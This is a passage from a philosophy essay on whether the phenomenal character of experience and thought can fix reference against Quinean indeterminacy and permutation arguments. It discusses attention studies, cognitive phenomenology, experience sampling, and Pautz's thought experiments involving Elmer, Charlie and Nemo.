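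White comes close to accepting the second alternative when he discusses Quine. He grants that a Quinean could reinterpret the psychologists' descriptions of grouping and attention along with everything else, as long as the evidence is limited to behaviour and the brain. He answers that psychologists identify these processes partly by their effects on experience, so first-person evidence has to count too. This position is consistent, but it relies on experience alone to rule out the reinterpretation. White's own complaint about other defenders of phenomenal intentionality then applies to him. One of them, Galen Strawson, says "It just can" when explaining how the quality of experience can pin down what we mean.

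One way to test whether the mechanism needs experience is to check whether attention can select things people are unaware of. *Pupillary responses to invisible brightness escape from attentional modulation* reports such a test. Participants viewed a bright patch and a dark patch with one eye and a constantly changing pattern with the other, which kept them unaware of the patches. A stream of visible letters at the centre of one patch held their attention there. The twelve people in the main analysis scored 52 per cent when tested on the hidden patches, no better than chance. They scored about 92 per cent on the letter task whether the patches were hidden or visible. Attention did not alter the pupils' response to the hidden brightness.

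That result fits Campbell's view, which White shares, that attention cannot make an object available for thought unless the person is conscious of it. But the support is weak, because the participants were attending to letters they could see, and a change in pupil size is very different from representing an object.

Models of attention support the opposite view. Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, trained an artificial neural network to name the objects in images and mark the area each covers. In one task, a dot appeared first and then several handwritten digits, and the network had to pick out the digit where the dot had been. It named the right digit in 99 per cent of 10,000 test images and marked its area almost perfectly. The network also reproduced, at least roughly, inattentional blindness and the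 effect of attention on contrast.

If that network has no experience, selecting and binding do not require any. But the network gives no reason to think that selecting and binding choose between co-occurring candidates. The area it marks is the area of the digit, of the digit's present stage and of its undetached parts taken together, and the researchers chose to mark the digit in the training examples. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept both points, but she still has to say how adding experience to the mechanism would settle which candidate is selected.

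### Permuting the objects of an experience

Perception seems better able to rule out permutations of reference than to rule out candidate referents that occur together, since nobody who looks at Flopsy sees Paris. Whether it can rule out permutations depends on what the content of an experience is.

Many philosophers understand that content as a condition of accuracy. An experience represents the world as being a certain way, and it is accurate if the world is that way. Suppose that a woman sees Flopsy, who is white, to the left of a second rabbit, Mopsy. Her experience is accurate if and only if Flopsy is white and is to the left of Mopsy. Now let π swap Flopsy with Paris and leave everything else where it is. As in the permutation theorem, we reassign objects and properties together:

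| What the experience represents | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The thing on the left | Flopsy | Paris |
| The thing on the right | Mopsy | Mopsy |
| The colour | being white | being the π-image of something white |
| The arrangement | *a* is to the left of *b* | *a* and *b* are the π-images of two things, the first to the left of the second |

The two interpretations give the same condition of accuracy:

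1. On the permuted interpretation, the experience is accurate if and only if Paris is the image of something white, and Paris and Mopsy are the images of two things of which the first is to the left of the second.
2. Paris is the image of Flopsy and of nothing else, and Mopsy is her own image.
3. So the experience is accurate if and only if Flopsy is white and is to the left of Mopsy.

In possible circumstances where Paris or Flopsy does not exist, we can leave everything in place, as Putnam did with his own examples. The two interpretations then agree in every possible circumstance. If the content of an experience is just the set of circumstances in which it would be accurate, that content does not determine which objects the experience is about.

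Reynolds's objection to Quine does not apply here. It relied on a speaker who stops believing in Mount Everest and therefore withholds assent from the clumsy translation. But seeing is not a kind of assent, and Flopsy will still look white to someone who no longer believes in Paris.

A better answer is that experience represents particular properties and does not merely set a condition. Flopsy looks *white*, not like something that has changed places with something white. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can hold that looking this way necessarily represents whiteness, which rules out the third row of the permuted interpretation, and they can say the same about being to the left. But this leaves the link between a way of looking and a property unexplained. As with thoughts about rabbits, the permuted interpretation doesn't change the experience, so pointing out how the rabbit looks doesn't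 refute it. Lewis's answer would also work here, since whiteness is far more natural than its replacement, but it doesn't rely on experience.

Even if this link holds, it concerns properties rather than particular objects. Suppose someone replaces Flopsy with another rabbit exactly like her while the woman blinks. The woman's experience has the same phenomenal character as before, but she now sees a different animal. That character can therefore represent at most that some white rabbit-shaped thing is in front of her, and cannot settle which one she sees. Causation could settle this, because light from the second rabbit now reaches her eyes, but a state with no phenomenal character could have the same cause.

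### When the seen object is part of the experience

Campbell's own relational view of perception offers a different solution. On this view, an experience of Flopsy has Flopsy herself as a constituent, so nobody can fully describe the experience without mentioning her. After the exchange during the blink, the woman has a different experience, although she cannot tell it from the first. Ávila Cañamares extends the view to attention, following a suggestion Campbell made to him in correspondence. On this account, attending to a rabbit differs in nature from attending to a rabbit stage, because the two have different constituents.

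On the relational view, Paris is not part of the woman's experience, so an interpretation that assigns Paris to her thought "That is white" is mistaken about what she is thinking. A sceptic may try to reinterpret "is a constituent of", but the relational theorist can give the same reply that Lewis gave about causation.

The view does less well when the candidates occur together. Whenever Flopsy is there to be a constituent of the experience, so are her facing surface, her present stage and her ears. Saying that the rabbit is the constituent, and not one of these, assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. A relational theorist could say that grouping and attention determine which one is the constituent, but the view would then face the same difficulties as accounts that appeal to grouping and attention.

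Ávila Cañamares raises a further problem. Most of what people say about rabbits concerns rabbits they are not looking at. We can't infer how the woman thinks of Flopsy's path behind a hedge, or what her word "something" ranges over, from the fact that Flopsy is a constituent of her experience. Her experience may fix what "that" refers to without fixing the reference of the general word "rabbit". He sees two ways to extend the result. One is to explain how demonstrative reference fixes what "every" and "some" range over, and the other is to give up Quine's view that speakers' commitments about what exists lie in what those words range over. He does not know whether either can succeed. Quine also wanted a single theory that covers numbers and subatomic particles as well as rabbits, but nobody can attend to a number by looking at it.

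Understanding an experience's content as the condition under which it is accurate has an advantage here, because it treats seeing and hallucinating alike. When a person hallucinates a white rabbit, her experience has such a condition, but the world doesn't meet it. On the relational view, the experience of seeing a rabbit has the rabbit itself as a constituent. Her hallucination has no rabbit as a constituent, so it must be a different kind of state from seeing, however similar it seems to her.

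The relational view is more awkward for phenomenal intentionality, because it implies that the brain in a vat that Horgan and Tienson say has our kind of content has no rabbits among the constituents of its experience. A relational theorist may reply that the rabbit contributes to what the experience is like, so seeing Flopsy and seeing her double differ in phenomenal character even though the woman cannot notice the difference. Phenomenal character would then distinguish Flopsy from her double, but only because the particular rabbit the woman sees is already part of that character.

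## Whether understanding has an experience of its own

Seeing cannot settle what people are thinking about when no rabbit is in view, but perhaps thinking comes with an experience that can. Cognitive phenomenology is the phenomenal character of thinking or understanding that is distinct from sensation, imagery, inner speech and emotion. Graham, Horgan and Tienson rely on it, and the usual evidence for it comes from phenomenal contrast arguments:

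1. Two cases are alike in sensation but differ in what the person understands.
2. The two cases also differ in what they are like for the person.
3. The best explanation of the felt difference is that understanding has a phenomenal character of its own.

The last step depends on how closely the two cases match. If they also differ in imagery or emotion, that may explain the felt difference just as well.

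### Same sounds, different understanding

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compared two men listening to the news in French: a Frenchman who speaks only French and an Englishman who speaks only English. The same sounds reach both men, but only the Frenchman understands them. Horgan and Tienson discuss a case of this kind and find it obvious that the two experiences differ, even if they are alike at a "relatively raw sensory level".

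But hearing involves more than this raw level. Speech is a nearly continuous stream of sound, which the Frenchman hears as separate words and the Englishman probably hears as a blur. The Frenchman may also picture the events, worry about them, or expect a sentence to end in a certain way. The two men differ in all these respects as well as in understanding.

Horgan and Tienson's own examples come closer to a fair comparison because they involve one listener who knows the language. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them. "Time flies" can be a cliché about how quickly time passes or an order to time flies with a stopwatch. Horgan and Tienson also ask the reader to hear "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" first without recognising it as English, and then as a sentence in which "dog" is sometimes a verb meaning "follow". The sentence then means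 that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs.

Here the grammar changes while the words stay the same. "Visiting" describes the relatives on one reading, and on the other someone visits them. "Time" changes from a noun to a verb, and a speaker would probably stress it differently. A critic can say that the listener merely notices a different grouping of the words, just as one can see an array of dots as rows or as columns.

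*Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) discusses another of Strawson's examples, which largely avoids this difficulty. The English sentence "Empedocles leaped" sounds the same as the German "Empedocles liebt", which means "Empedocles loves". Both consist of a name and a verb, so someone who knows both languages can group the words in the same way while understanding them differently. But she may still picture a man jumping in one case and a man in love in the other.

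In *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), Charles Siewert considers thoughts that occur without any sentence. He describes walking from his restaurant table to pay the bill when it struck him that his absorption in the topic of his book made the world seem full of examples of it, much as becoming a parent had made the world seem full of babies. He needed several lines to write this down, but the thought had come and gone before he reached the cashier, and he says that he had uttered nothing. If he is right that no words came to him, inner speech cannot explain the difference in experience between having the thought and not yet having had it. But other things also changed as he crossed the room, and the only evidence that there were no words is his recollection.

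Uriah Kriegel's example goes further by removing sensation from both sides of the comparison. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, describes it as involving a person who has no sensations, emotions, pains or pleasures but can still reason about mathematics. Kriegel asks what this reasoning is like for her. If it is like anything, nothing sensory could account for that, but someone who doubts that cognitive phenomenology exists will reply that it isn't like anything.

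### Images, words and feelings

Pitt's list of critics includes Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, Michael Tye and Briggs Wright, and Jesse Prinz. Such critics hold that familiar experiences such as imagery, inner speech and emotion account for the contrasts. Understanding may cause these experiences without being one itself. Someone who hears "Your car is on fire" and understands it will feel alarmed, but the alarm is an effect of understanding the sentence.

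In 2005, William Robinson explained Siewert's walk to the cashier in this way. He thought he had had similar experiences, which he believed consisted of a few words of inner speech, perhaps a vague diagram or other imagery, and a feeling of satisfaction at having thought of something interesting.

Horgan and Tienson reply that people often think without putting their thoughts into words. For example, someone in a woodshop may reach for a tool inside a cabinet while discussing philosophy with a friend. Horgan and Tienson hold that there is something it is like to think that the tool is in there, even though all the words in the person's mind concern philosophy. The example makes it unlikely that inner speech explains every case, but the experience might still consist of picturing the cabinet or feeling ready to reach for the tool. They add that when we do think in words, we experience the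 words as meaning something. A critic can agree and still hold that this experience involves only images and feelings.

Elisabetta Sacchi reversed the strategy in 2016 by looking for a similarity between experiences of different sounds. In her example, a man who is fluent in English and Italian hears "A cat is on the mat" and then "Un gatto è sul tappeto". The sounds have little in common, but he understands the same thing each time and is aware of this. Sacchi concludes that the two experiences share something that is not sensory.

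Pitt finds this persuasive but not decisive, because the man's two experiences may share only a general feeling of understanding, or a lack of bewilderment. The man might also picture the same cat both times. A general feeling of understanding would do little to fix reference, since it could accompany any sentence, and Putnam's hypnotised subject had it without grasping any meaning. Pitt likewise believes that the cases used in contrast arguments reveal cognitive phenomenology, but considers them too open to competing explanations to settle the matter.

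Some critics say that when they examine their own minds, they find sensations, images and feelings but no further experience of thinking. Pitt suggests that the experience is easy to miss because it is faint and brief, and because inner speech nearly always accompanies it, but Horgan and Tienson think that nobody who pays attention can miss it. If Pitt is right, a critic's failure to find the experience is weak evidence that it does not exist. But reports of finding it in a contrast case are also less trustworthy, because more vivid experiences may be changing at the same time.

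Carruthers and Veillet also give an argument that does not depend on introspection. It uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has lived in a room without colours. When she leaves and sees red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Carruthers and Veillet hold that every phenomenal property leaves a gap of this kind between the physical facts and the experience. They argue that the contents of thoughts leave no such gap, so these contents are not phenomenal.

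Pitt answers with a variation in which a device in Mary's room blocks all her thinking but leaves her senses working normally. When someone turns it off, she thinks for the first time, and Pitt says she learns what thinking is like. A critic will deny that her experience would change. But Carruthers and Veillet had claimed that such a gap is inconceivable, and Pitt's story does seem conceivable. The story weakens their argument, though it doesn't show that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own.

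Tye and Wright borrow an argument from Peter Geach. They say that a thought does not unfold over time as a tune does, so it cannot be part of the stream of consciousness or have a phenomenal character. Pitt replies that thoughts may be very brief but still take some time.

### Sampling thoughts at random moments

Psychologists had a similar dispute about a century ago. Oswald Külpe and his colleagues in Würzburg reported that people sometimes think without images. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, maintained that a well-trained observer would always find at least a faint image. Neither side could persuade the other, and the dispute helped discredit introspection as a scientific method.

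Descriptive Experience Sampling is a modern attempt to collect better reports. Each participant carries a beeper that goes off at random moments. She immediately writes down what she was experiencing just as the beep began, and an investigator interviews her about it within 24 hours. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, used this method to describe ten moments from each of 30 participants. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, the researchers grouped students in large introductory psychology classes by level of psychological distress, then selected the participants at random.

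The researchers classified 22 per cent of the moments as including unsymbolized thinking, an explicit thought without any experience of words, images or other symbols. In one of Hurlburt and Akhter's examples, a woman wonders whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his truck. The thought is definitely about Julio and those two vehicles, but she reports no words or pictures.

Eight of the 30 students had no unsymbolized thinking in any of their ten moments, while the highest frequency for a student was 80 per cent. If every student had had the same 22 per cent chance of it at each moment, we would expect only two or three to have none. The larger number suggests that people really differ, either in how they think or in how they describe it.

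One such report came from an interview with a woman called Evelyn, who had been watching a television commercial for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper it was than her cable company. She worded this thought in at least four ways, all with the same meaning. People who report inner speech usually learn to give the exact words with confidence, and their wording stays much more consistent than hers was. Evelyn also kept to her account when the interviewer suggested that the thought might have been in words or pictures.

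Carruthers objected that people who gave earlier reports of this kind may have been interpreting themselves without realising it. People asked to choose among identical items tend to pick one on the right, but then say they chose it because it was better. Carruthers suspected that Diane had done something similar. She was looking at a box of cereal when the beeper went off, and she reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it and thinking that it might go to waste because she did not usually eat breakfast. Anyone who knew her habits could have guessed that she was thinking this.

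Hurlburt and Akhter reply that the same objection would apply to reports of inner speech. They also point out that many participants believe wordless thinking is impossible, so they are unlikely to report it as a guess. Beginners more often make the opposite mistake of reporting inner speech and later withdrawing the report. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Diane invented the wordlessness, but it is less effective against Carruthers's view, which accepts that people have wordless thoughts and denies only that these thoughts are conscious. Diane may have noticed correctly that there were no words in her mind, and then inferred what she was thinking.

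The interviewer may also influence the answers. New participants often hesitate between calling such an experience a "thought" and a "feeling", and need help working out what they mean. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer giving this help could lead participants towards unsymbolized thinking, and they call for studies by unrelated investigators. They also do not try to distinguish very faint images from none at all, which they consider difficult or impossible. The 22 per cent figure is therefore a measure of how often people reported no symbols, and Titchener could still have said that they overlooked some.

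Even if the reports are accurate, they are more directly relevant to Siewert's example than to Strawson's. Hurlburt and Akhter insist that unsymbolized thinking is a complete experience in itself, whereas the experience of understanding a sentence accompanies the words. The reports are also relevant to Tye and Wright's argument, because participants typically describe an unsymbolized thought as present all at once, without the sequence of a spoken sentence, yet lasting about as long as other thoughts. This suggests that a thought does not have to unfold like a tune to be conscious.

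### From how a thought feels to what it is about

A critic can accept that there is something it is like to think, provided that images, inner speech and emotions supply all of it. Pitt, in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, defends three stronger claims about the phenomenal character of conscious thoughts:

- It is *proprietary*, meaning that it differs from the character of every other kind of conscious state.
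- It is *distinctive*, meaning that different thoughts differ in it.
- It is *individuative*, meaning that it makes a thought the thought it is by giving it its content.

Strawson's news broadcast example compares understanding with not understanding, so it bears only on whether thought has a proprietary character. Even if the same feeling of understanding accompanied every sentence, the Frenchman's experience would still differ from the Englishman's. The two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" and of the sentence about Empedocles are better evidence that the character is distinctive, if we can set imagery and grammar aside. But they support this only for a few pairs of thoughts, and it is much less clear that thinking a city has 400,000 inhabitants feels different from thinking it has 400,001.

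None of these cases shows that the character is individuative. If thoughts with different contents always felt different, for every possible thinker, content would supervene on phenomenal character. But as with the side and area of a square, this would not tell us which explains which. The two readings might feel different *because* they have different contents. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that defenders of phenomenal intentionality need a separate reason to think that the feeling explains the content. Representationalists hold the opposite view, that what a state represents explains what it is like.

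If the critics are right about the contrast cases, defenders of the individuative claim cannot rely on imagery instead. Bailey and Richards imagine two people with exactly similar images of a plate of meatloaf. One believes that dinner will be meatloaf, and the other is thinking that soy loaf would be a healthy alternative. The image does not determine either thought, so the phenomenal character that fixes content would have to be non-sensory.

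Bailey and Richards doubt that non-sensory feelings could do this either. A person could have infinitely many thoughts, and a finite mind is unlikely to have a separate, simple feeling for each one. The feelings would therefore need parts that combine, as words combine into sentences. But it is hard to say which parts make up the feeling of thinking that Clinton would have been a more successful candidate than Kerry. Bailey and Richards argue that we could identify such parts only by assuming that they match the parts of the thought's content, which suggests that the content is prior to the feeling.

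A related worry is that experiences can change when they combine. A grey square, for example, looks different inside a darker one. If thoughts changed in this way, someone who thought "It is raining and it is cold" might not be thinking that it is raining. Pitt agrees that this would be a very good reason to reject his view.

Pitt's own argument for the individuative claim starts instead from our knowledge of what we are thinking. Even if that argument succeeds, getting from content to reference takes a further step. Tim Bayne and Tom McClelland pointed out that seeing a particular shade of blue feels different from thinking of it, although both states seem to have the same content. Pitt replies that the states have different contents but refer to the same colour. This protects his claim that phenomenal character constitutes content, but it also means that two states can feel different and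 still refer to the same thing. Permutations still raise the opposite possibility, that what a thought refers to could vary while its feeling stays the same.

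## Whether thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts

Horgan and Tienson (2002) apply cognitive phenomenology to Quine's example. They think it "plainly false" that nothing settles whether a person is thinking that rabbits have tails or that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. They say that there is something it is like to think each of these thoughts, and that it differs between the two. In 2007, with Graham, they made the same claim about the thoughts "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts".

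Horgan and Tienson distinguish two aspects of what it is like to have a thought. One depends on the attitude, so wondering whether rabbits have tails feels different from believing that they do. The other depends on the content and stays the same when a person stops wondering and starts believing. Only the second aspect could help to answer Quine.

Galen Strawson holds that experience simply has this power. He was answering a puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the puzzle, a function called "quus" gives the same results as addition except for numbers too large for anyone to compute. Everything a person has ever done with the word "plus", or could do with it, fits both functions, so it is hard to say what makes her mean addition rather than quus. Kripke considered whether a special experience could determine which she means, but he compared such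 experiences to raw feelings, like a depression that isn't about anything. Strawson holds that the experience of thinking is already about something. He writes that if God could look into his mind and knew his causal circumstances, God would certainly know what he was thinking about.

In another blog post, Schwarz finds this kind of claim incoherent if the feel is a basic property with no further role. He compares it to saying that a comfy chair represents the Spanish Inquisition simply by being that chair. A reader seems to reply that a state has content if we can assess it for accuracy, and that we can assess a visual experience this way just because of what it is like. This is plausible for seeing a crooked picture but less so for thinking, where people disagree about whether there is any such feel.

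### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Almost everything differs between "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". The second is longer, takes more effort, and contains a technical word that many people know only from philosophy. It may also call up images of ears and feet. For a fair comparison, we would have to keep the following the same:

- the words the person hears in inner speech
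- her images and bodily feelings
- what she attends to, such as the whole animal or one of its ears
- what she is disposed to say, infer and imagine next

The last of these is the hardest to keep the same. A person thinking about undetached rabbit parts in ordinary English will say there are many of them where there is one rabbit. To keep her words and inferences unchanged, she would have to think about the parts while saying "Lo, a rabbit" to herself and counting as usual. It is hard to see how anyone could do this deliberately. If she decides to mean the parts, she will probably remind herself of the decision or picture the parts, which would make the comparison unfair.

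Even a fair comparison would show only that the two thoughts differ. Quine can accept that, because an interpreter who takes "rabbit" to apply to rabbit parts can take "undetached rabbit part" to apply to something else. Horgan and Tienson therefore need the stronger claim that only a thought about a rabbit can feel the way thinking "Lo, a rabbit" does.

They urge readers to pay attention to their own experience. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reports trying this with the thought that George Bush was President of the United States. The first time, the thought came with sights and sounds from one of Bush's speeches on CNN. After a short break he had the thought again and noticed nothing distinctive. He adds that when a class of students tries this, their reports vary wildly. He is tempted to conclude that people's theories influence what they find, which would be devastating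 for the method. A defender can reply that only the images changed and that a fainter feel was there both times. But if people cannot reliably find the feel of one simple thought, their reports are weak evidence about the difference between two very similar ones.

### Exchanging the two feels

Introspection can't provide a fair comparison, so Pautz turns to thought experiments in which only the feel of thinking varies. Everything sensory stays the same, including images, emotions and inner speech. So do all the functional facts, such as what people are disposed to do and how their states are connected to their surroundings.

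Suppose that a man called Elmer has one feel, R, when he says "There's a rabbit", and another, U, when he says "There's an undetached rabbit part". Now suppose that R and U had been exchanged throughout his life. Elmer still looks at the whole animal and uses his words as before. He still insists that he is thinking about the rabbit and not just a part of it. Pautz's argument then runs:

1. R and U are distinct from all sensory properties.
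2. Distinct phenomenal properties can be freely recombined, so the exchange is possible.
3. If R and U determine what Elmer thinks, the altered Elmer is thinking of a rabbit part when he says "There's a rabbit".
4. But that is absurd, since he is exactly like the original Elmer in all sensory and functional respects.
5. So R and U do not determine what Elmer thinks.

Step 4 is less secure than it looks. Elmer's insistence is poor evidence for it, because if U does make his thoughts about parts, he is correctly reporting that he is thinking about a part. His attention to the whole rabbit doesn't settle the matter either, since he is attending to all its undetached parts too. Step 4 depends on the judgement that what people think about can't change unless something they could notice or report also changes. That seems plausible, but a defender of phenomenal intentionality may reject it. Many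 philosophers think that two people could behave alike even though red things look to one the way green things look to the other. Pautz replies that he can't imagine exchanging R and U, which makes him doubt that they exist.

The exchange also affects Elmer's beliefs about number. Suppose the altered Elmer sees one rabbit and says "There is exactly one rabbit here." If only R and U have changed places, he believes that there is exactly one undetached rabbit part, which is false. To make his beliefs true, we would also have to change what it is like for him to think about sameness and number, just as the linguist had to retranslate "same" and "two". If feels determine content, one Elmer could be nearly always wrong about how many rabbits there are and another nearly always right, with no difference in what they say, see or do.

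### Taking the feels away

The determinacy argument also needs the claim that we could not have thoughts as determinate as ours without a special feel of thinking. To test this, Pautz imagines a human population exactly like ours in every sensory and functional respect, but without that feel. Elmer, one of its members, is out hunting when he sees a rabbit. He attends to the whole animal, feels hungry, pictures it as his dinner and says, "Lo, a rabbit."

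According to Pautz, Graham, Horgan and Tienson have to say that nothing settles whether this Elmer wants to eat a rabbit or undetached rabbit parts, although the real Elmer definitely wants a rabbit. But all the evidence, from Elmer's point of view and from ours, suggests the two men's thoughts are equally determinate. This case should be easier to accept than the exchange, because anyone who believes thinking has a special feel will suppose we can remove it, and anyone who doesn't will think the case describes us as we are.

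Horgan and Graham think it is obvious that our thoughts are determinate. Their counterparts in this population say so in the same words, but they are mistaken if determinacy requires a special feel. So confidence that our thoughts are determinate does not show that we have the feel. Horgan and Graham could answer that their confidence is based on a feel their counterparts lack, but the counterparts would give the same answer.

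Pautz also doubts that we can imagine losing only the special experience of understanding. Suppose a friend says "Let's go to the bar later", and you picture the local bar and ask what time. Pautz says he cannot imagine a case in which you hear, picture and feel everything just as before but lack that experience. It doesn't help to imagine knowing no English, because the sounds and images would then change too.

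Strawson suggested to Pautz that in this case he would just be very bored. Pautz replied that he would not, since his feelings and reactions would be the same as before. He added that boredom is a single change, whereas losing the feel of every thought should change his experience in many ways. We can easily imagine losing our hearing while everything looks the same. If thinking has a feel as distinct as sound, it is puzzling that we can't imagine losing that feel while the rest of our experience stays the same. This difficulty is some evidence that the feel doesn't exist, though it would be weaker evidence if Pitt is right that the feel is faint. Horgan told Pautz that he was using similar cases to argue that the feel exists, so this test may depend on people's theories as much as Wilson's did.

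### A baby, a clock and a mind without senses

If Strawson is right, there is a feel that by itself makes a person think that two plus two equals four. Pautz tests this by imagining that someone alters the part of a baby's brain responsible for such feels, so that the baby has this one for a few seconds and is otherwise unchanged. The baby can't count and has no concept of addition, so Pautz concludes that it is not thinking that two plus two equals four.

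A more extreme case is Nemo, who has the same rich series of thinking feels as we do but has never had a sensation. He has never seen a wall, heard a word, felt his body, pictured anything or even seemed to act. If these feels determine content, Nemo believes that two plus two equals four and, to use Horgan and Tienson's example, that a picture is hanging on the wall behind him. Pautz thinks we can rule this out just by considering what it takes to have such beliefs. Kriegel also describes a person without sensations who reasons about mathematics, but Kriegel asks us to suppose that the person can reason, whereas Pautz asks whether the feels alone would give Nemo that ability.

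Horgan and Tienson might reply that they never meant a feel to be enough by itself, since in one passage they require a thinker to have a sufficiently rich network of other actual and possible states. Pautz answers that the baby has many other experiences, but these may not be the right ones for arithmetic. His case of Charlie, an adult with ordinary experiences and abilities, is more convincing. Charlie has the feel that supposedly goes with believing that there is a picture behind him. But the sentence in his inner speech is "There is a clock on the wall", he is disposed to imagine a clock, and if someone asked him the time he would turn around to look. Charlie seems to believe that there is a clock behind him, whatever additional feel he has.

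A defender could say instead that the feel gives Charlie and the rest of us some shared content, but that ordinary words such as "picture" can't express it. Pautz, who credits David Chalmers and Angela Mendelovici with raising this possibility, replies that we have no reason to believe in such a content unless someone can at least indicate what it is. The suggestion would also help little with Quine's problem, because a content that doesn't distinguish a picture from a clock is unlikely to distinguish a rabbit from its parts.

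### Whether feels can be freely recombined

The cases of the exchange, the baby, Charlie and Nemo are possible only if the feel of a thought can occur with any set of sensations and abilities, or with none. Pautz derives this from the defenders' claim that the feel of thinking is distinct from everything sensory. Sounds are distinct from colours, and any series of sounds could accompany any series of colours. He argues that if the feel of thinking is distinct in the same way, it should be just as independent.

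Siewert rejects the premise. He considers a case much like the baby's and calls it impossible, because he thinks the feel of a thought can't occur apart from a wider mental life. Defenders could extend this holist reply to Elmer, Charlie and Nemo, but they would then have to explain *why* these cases are impossible.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson could explain why the baby couldn't have the feel by identifying the feel with a functional property the baby lacks, such as a complex set of relations to other beliefs, experience and behaviour. But functional facts would then determine what we think about, which they deny.

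Pautz suggests another reply on their behalf, based on Chris Swoyer's view of physical properties. On that view, an electric charge is more than a set of dispositions to attract and repel other things, but nothing could have the charge without the dispositions. In the same way, the feel of thinking that two plus two equals four might be distinct from the ability to count but impossible without it. The feel of thinking about rabbits and the feel of thinking about pictures would each have its own necessary connections with images, inferences and actions.

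This makes all four cases impossible, but Pautz objects that it adds unexplained principles, which we ought to keep to a minimum. The defenders already seem to need some to connect brain states with the feels of thoughts, and now they need more to connect each feel with a person's other experiences and abilities. Saying that the feel simply consists in having a certain belief, and that beliefs require abilities, would not help, because we could then ask why these beliefs require those abilities. The connections would also be vague. For example, it is unclear whether the feel of thinking about a picture requires a disposition to visualise one, and Pautz finds it objectionable to suppose that basic truths about what is possible are vague.

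These are reasons to avoid the reply if we can, but they don't prove it false. Pautz accepts unexplained principles connecting the brain with sensory experience, though he hopes that a handful will be enough. Things can also be distinct without being independent. The pitch of a sound is distinct from its loudness, but we can't hear a pitch that has no loudness. Perhaps thinking similarly needs some sensory accompaniment, in which case Nemo is impossible. But the same pitch can be loud or soft, so this kind of dependence would not prevent R and U from changing places.

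We could rule out the exchange only if R were tied to how Elmer talks, counts and acts when he says "rabbit", and U to how he does these things when he says "undetached rabbit part". No one who talked, counted and acted as we do about rabbits could then have U in place of R. But we could then tell from the sensory and functional facts which of the two feels Elmer has. The reply therefore protects the claim that feels determine content, but it makes it harder to argue that only a feel of thinking *could* determine it.

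### Whether feel and content vary together

Horgan and Tienson claim that creatures whose experiences feel the same always have the same content. Bailey and Richards point out that, even if true, this claim would still allow creatures with very different experiences, or none, to have that content. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's experiments, blind people received camera images as patterns of touch on their backs. Horgan and Tienson's claim does not rule out that these people had the same perceptual content as someone seeing.

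If the same content can occur without the feel, there seems little reason to say that we have the content *because* of what the feel is like. Bailey and Richards conclude that neither the feel nor the content can change unless the other does. But representationalists, who explain the feel in terms of the content, can accept this too.

*Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) answers this objection for perception by drawing on the philosopher Edmund Husserl. It distinguishes bare sensations, which are not about anything, from the complete experience of an object that they help produce. The content of that experience concerns what it would take for the object to appear more fully, as when someone walks around a house and sees the back. The paper argues that because both the complete experience and its content come from sensations, phenomenal character can come first even if the two vary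 together. But this reply would be hard to extend to "Lo, a rabbit", because Horgan and Tienson need a feel of thinking that is distinct from sensation, and they describe it as about something from the start.

Bailey and Richards also apply their doubt about how feelings combine to the rabbit example. They compare two sentences:

- "Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets."
- "There are subsets and there are rabbit tails and there are undetached rabbit parts."

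The same images might accompany both sentences, even if there are images of subsets. But the sentences differ in meaning, since the second does not specify how the subsets, tails and parts are related. A feel that determined content would have to reflect that relation, and it is unclear which element of the feel could do so. A special non-sensory feel might distinguish the two thoughts, but it is just as unclear which of its parts could reflect the relation. Bailey and Richards also note the irony that if Quine were right that these thoughts are indeterminate, it would not matter if they felt the same, because the shared feel could determine their shared, indeterminate content.

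### Permuted thoughts

Graham, Horgan and Tienson base their claim about felt differences on rabbits and their parts, which are present together. Pautz comes closer to a permutation in a footnote about another duplicate of Elmer. The duplicate sees a rabbit and says "There is a rabbit", but he has the feel that supposedly goes with believing there is a spaceship. If the feel determines his belief, he believes there is a spaceship, although nobody could find this out.

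That man's belief is false. We can use π, the earlier permutation of Flopsy, Paris and Rover, to construct a case in which the beliefs keep their truth values. In this case, a woman has the feel of thinking about Paris whenever she says "Flopsy", and her other feels have changed to match. If feels determine content, her belief when she says "Flopsy is a rabbit" is about Paris, and it is true exactly when ours is. This case is harder to dismiss than Elmer's because she makes no mistakes, even about how many rabbits there are.

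However, it is uncertain whether the permuted predicates have corresponding feels. For people who have worked through the earlier tables, thinking "Paris is the π-image of a rabbit" surely feels different from thinking "Flopsy is a rabbit". But the words, effort and images also differ, so this comparison is no fairer than the one with undetached rabbit parts.

A person who has never heard of a permutation can't make even this comparison. The permuted interpretation doesn't require her to have the concept of a π-image, so a defender can't simply take this as evidence that her thoughts are about rabbits and not about π-images. The interpretation assigns a different set of objects to her simple thought "rabbit". We don't know what a simple thought about those objects would be like, so she might already be having one.

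A thinker may not need to compare thinking of a rabbit with thinking of undetached rabbit parts for the feel of her thought to determine which she is thinking of. Someone who had only ever seen red would still be seeing red, even without having compared it with green. But a felt difference between thinking of Flopsy and thinking of Paris would not be enough, because the permuted interpretation preserves that difference.

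Defenders who let the thinker's surroundings help fix reference need not rely only on how a thought feels, but Strawson does not allow himself that help with the number 2. Suppose π exchanges 2 and 3, and we adjust the meanings of "plus", "even", "less than" and "is the number of" to match. A person thinking of 2 may notice that it is even, that it comes just after 1, and that it is the number of a rabbit's ears. In the adjusted senses, all of this is true of 3. Strawson therefore has to say that her experience picks out 2 itself and not merely its place among the other numbers, but he does not explain how.

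## Whether facts about reference can be deduced without facts about experience

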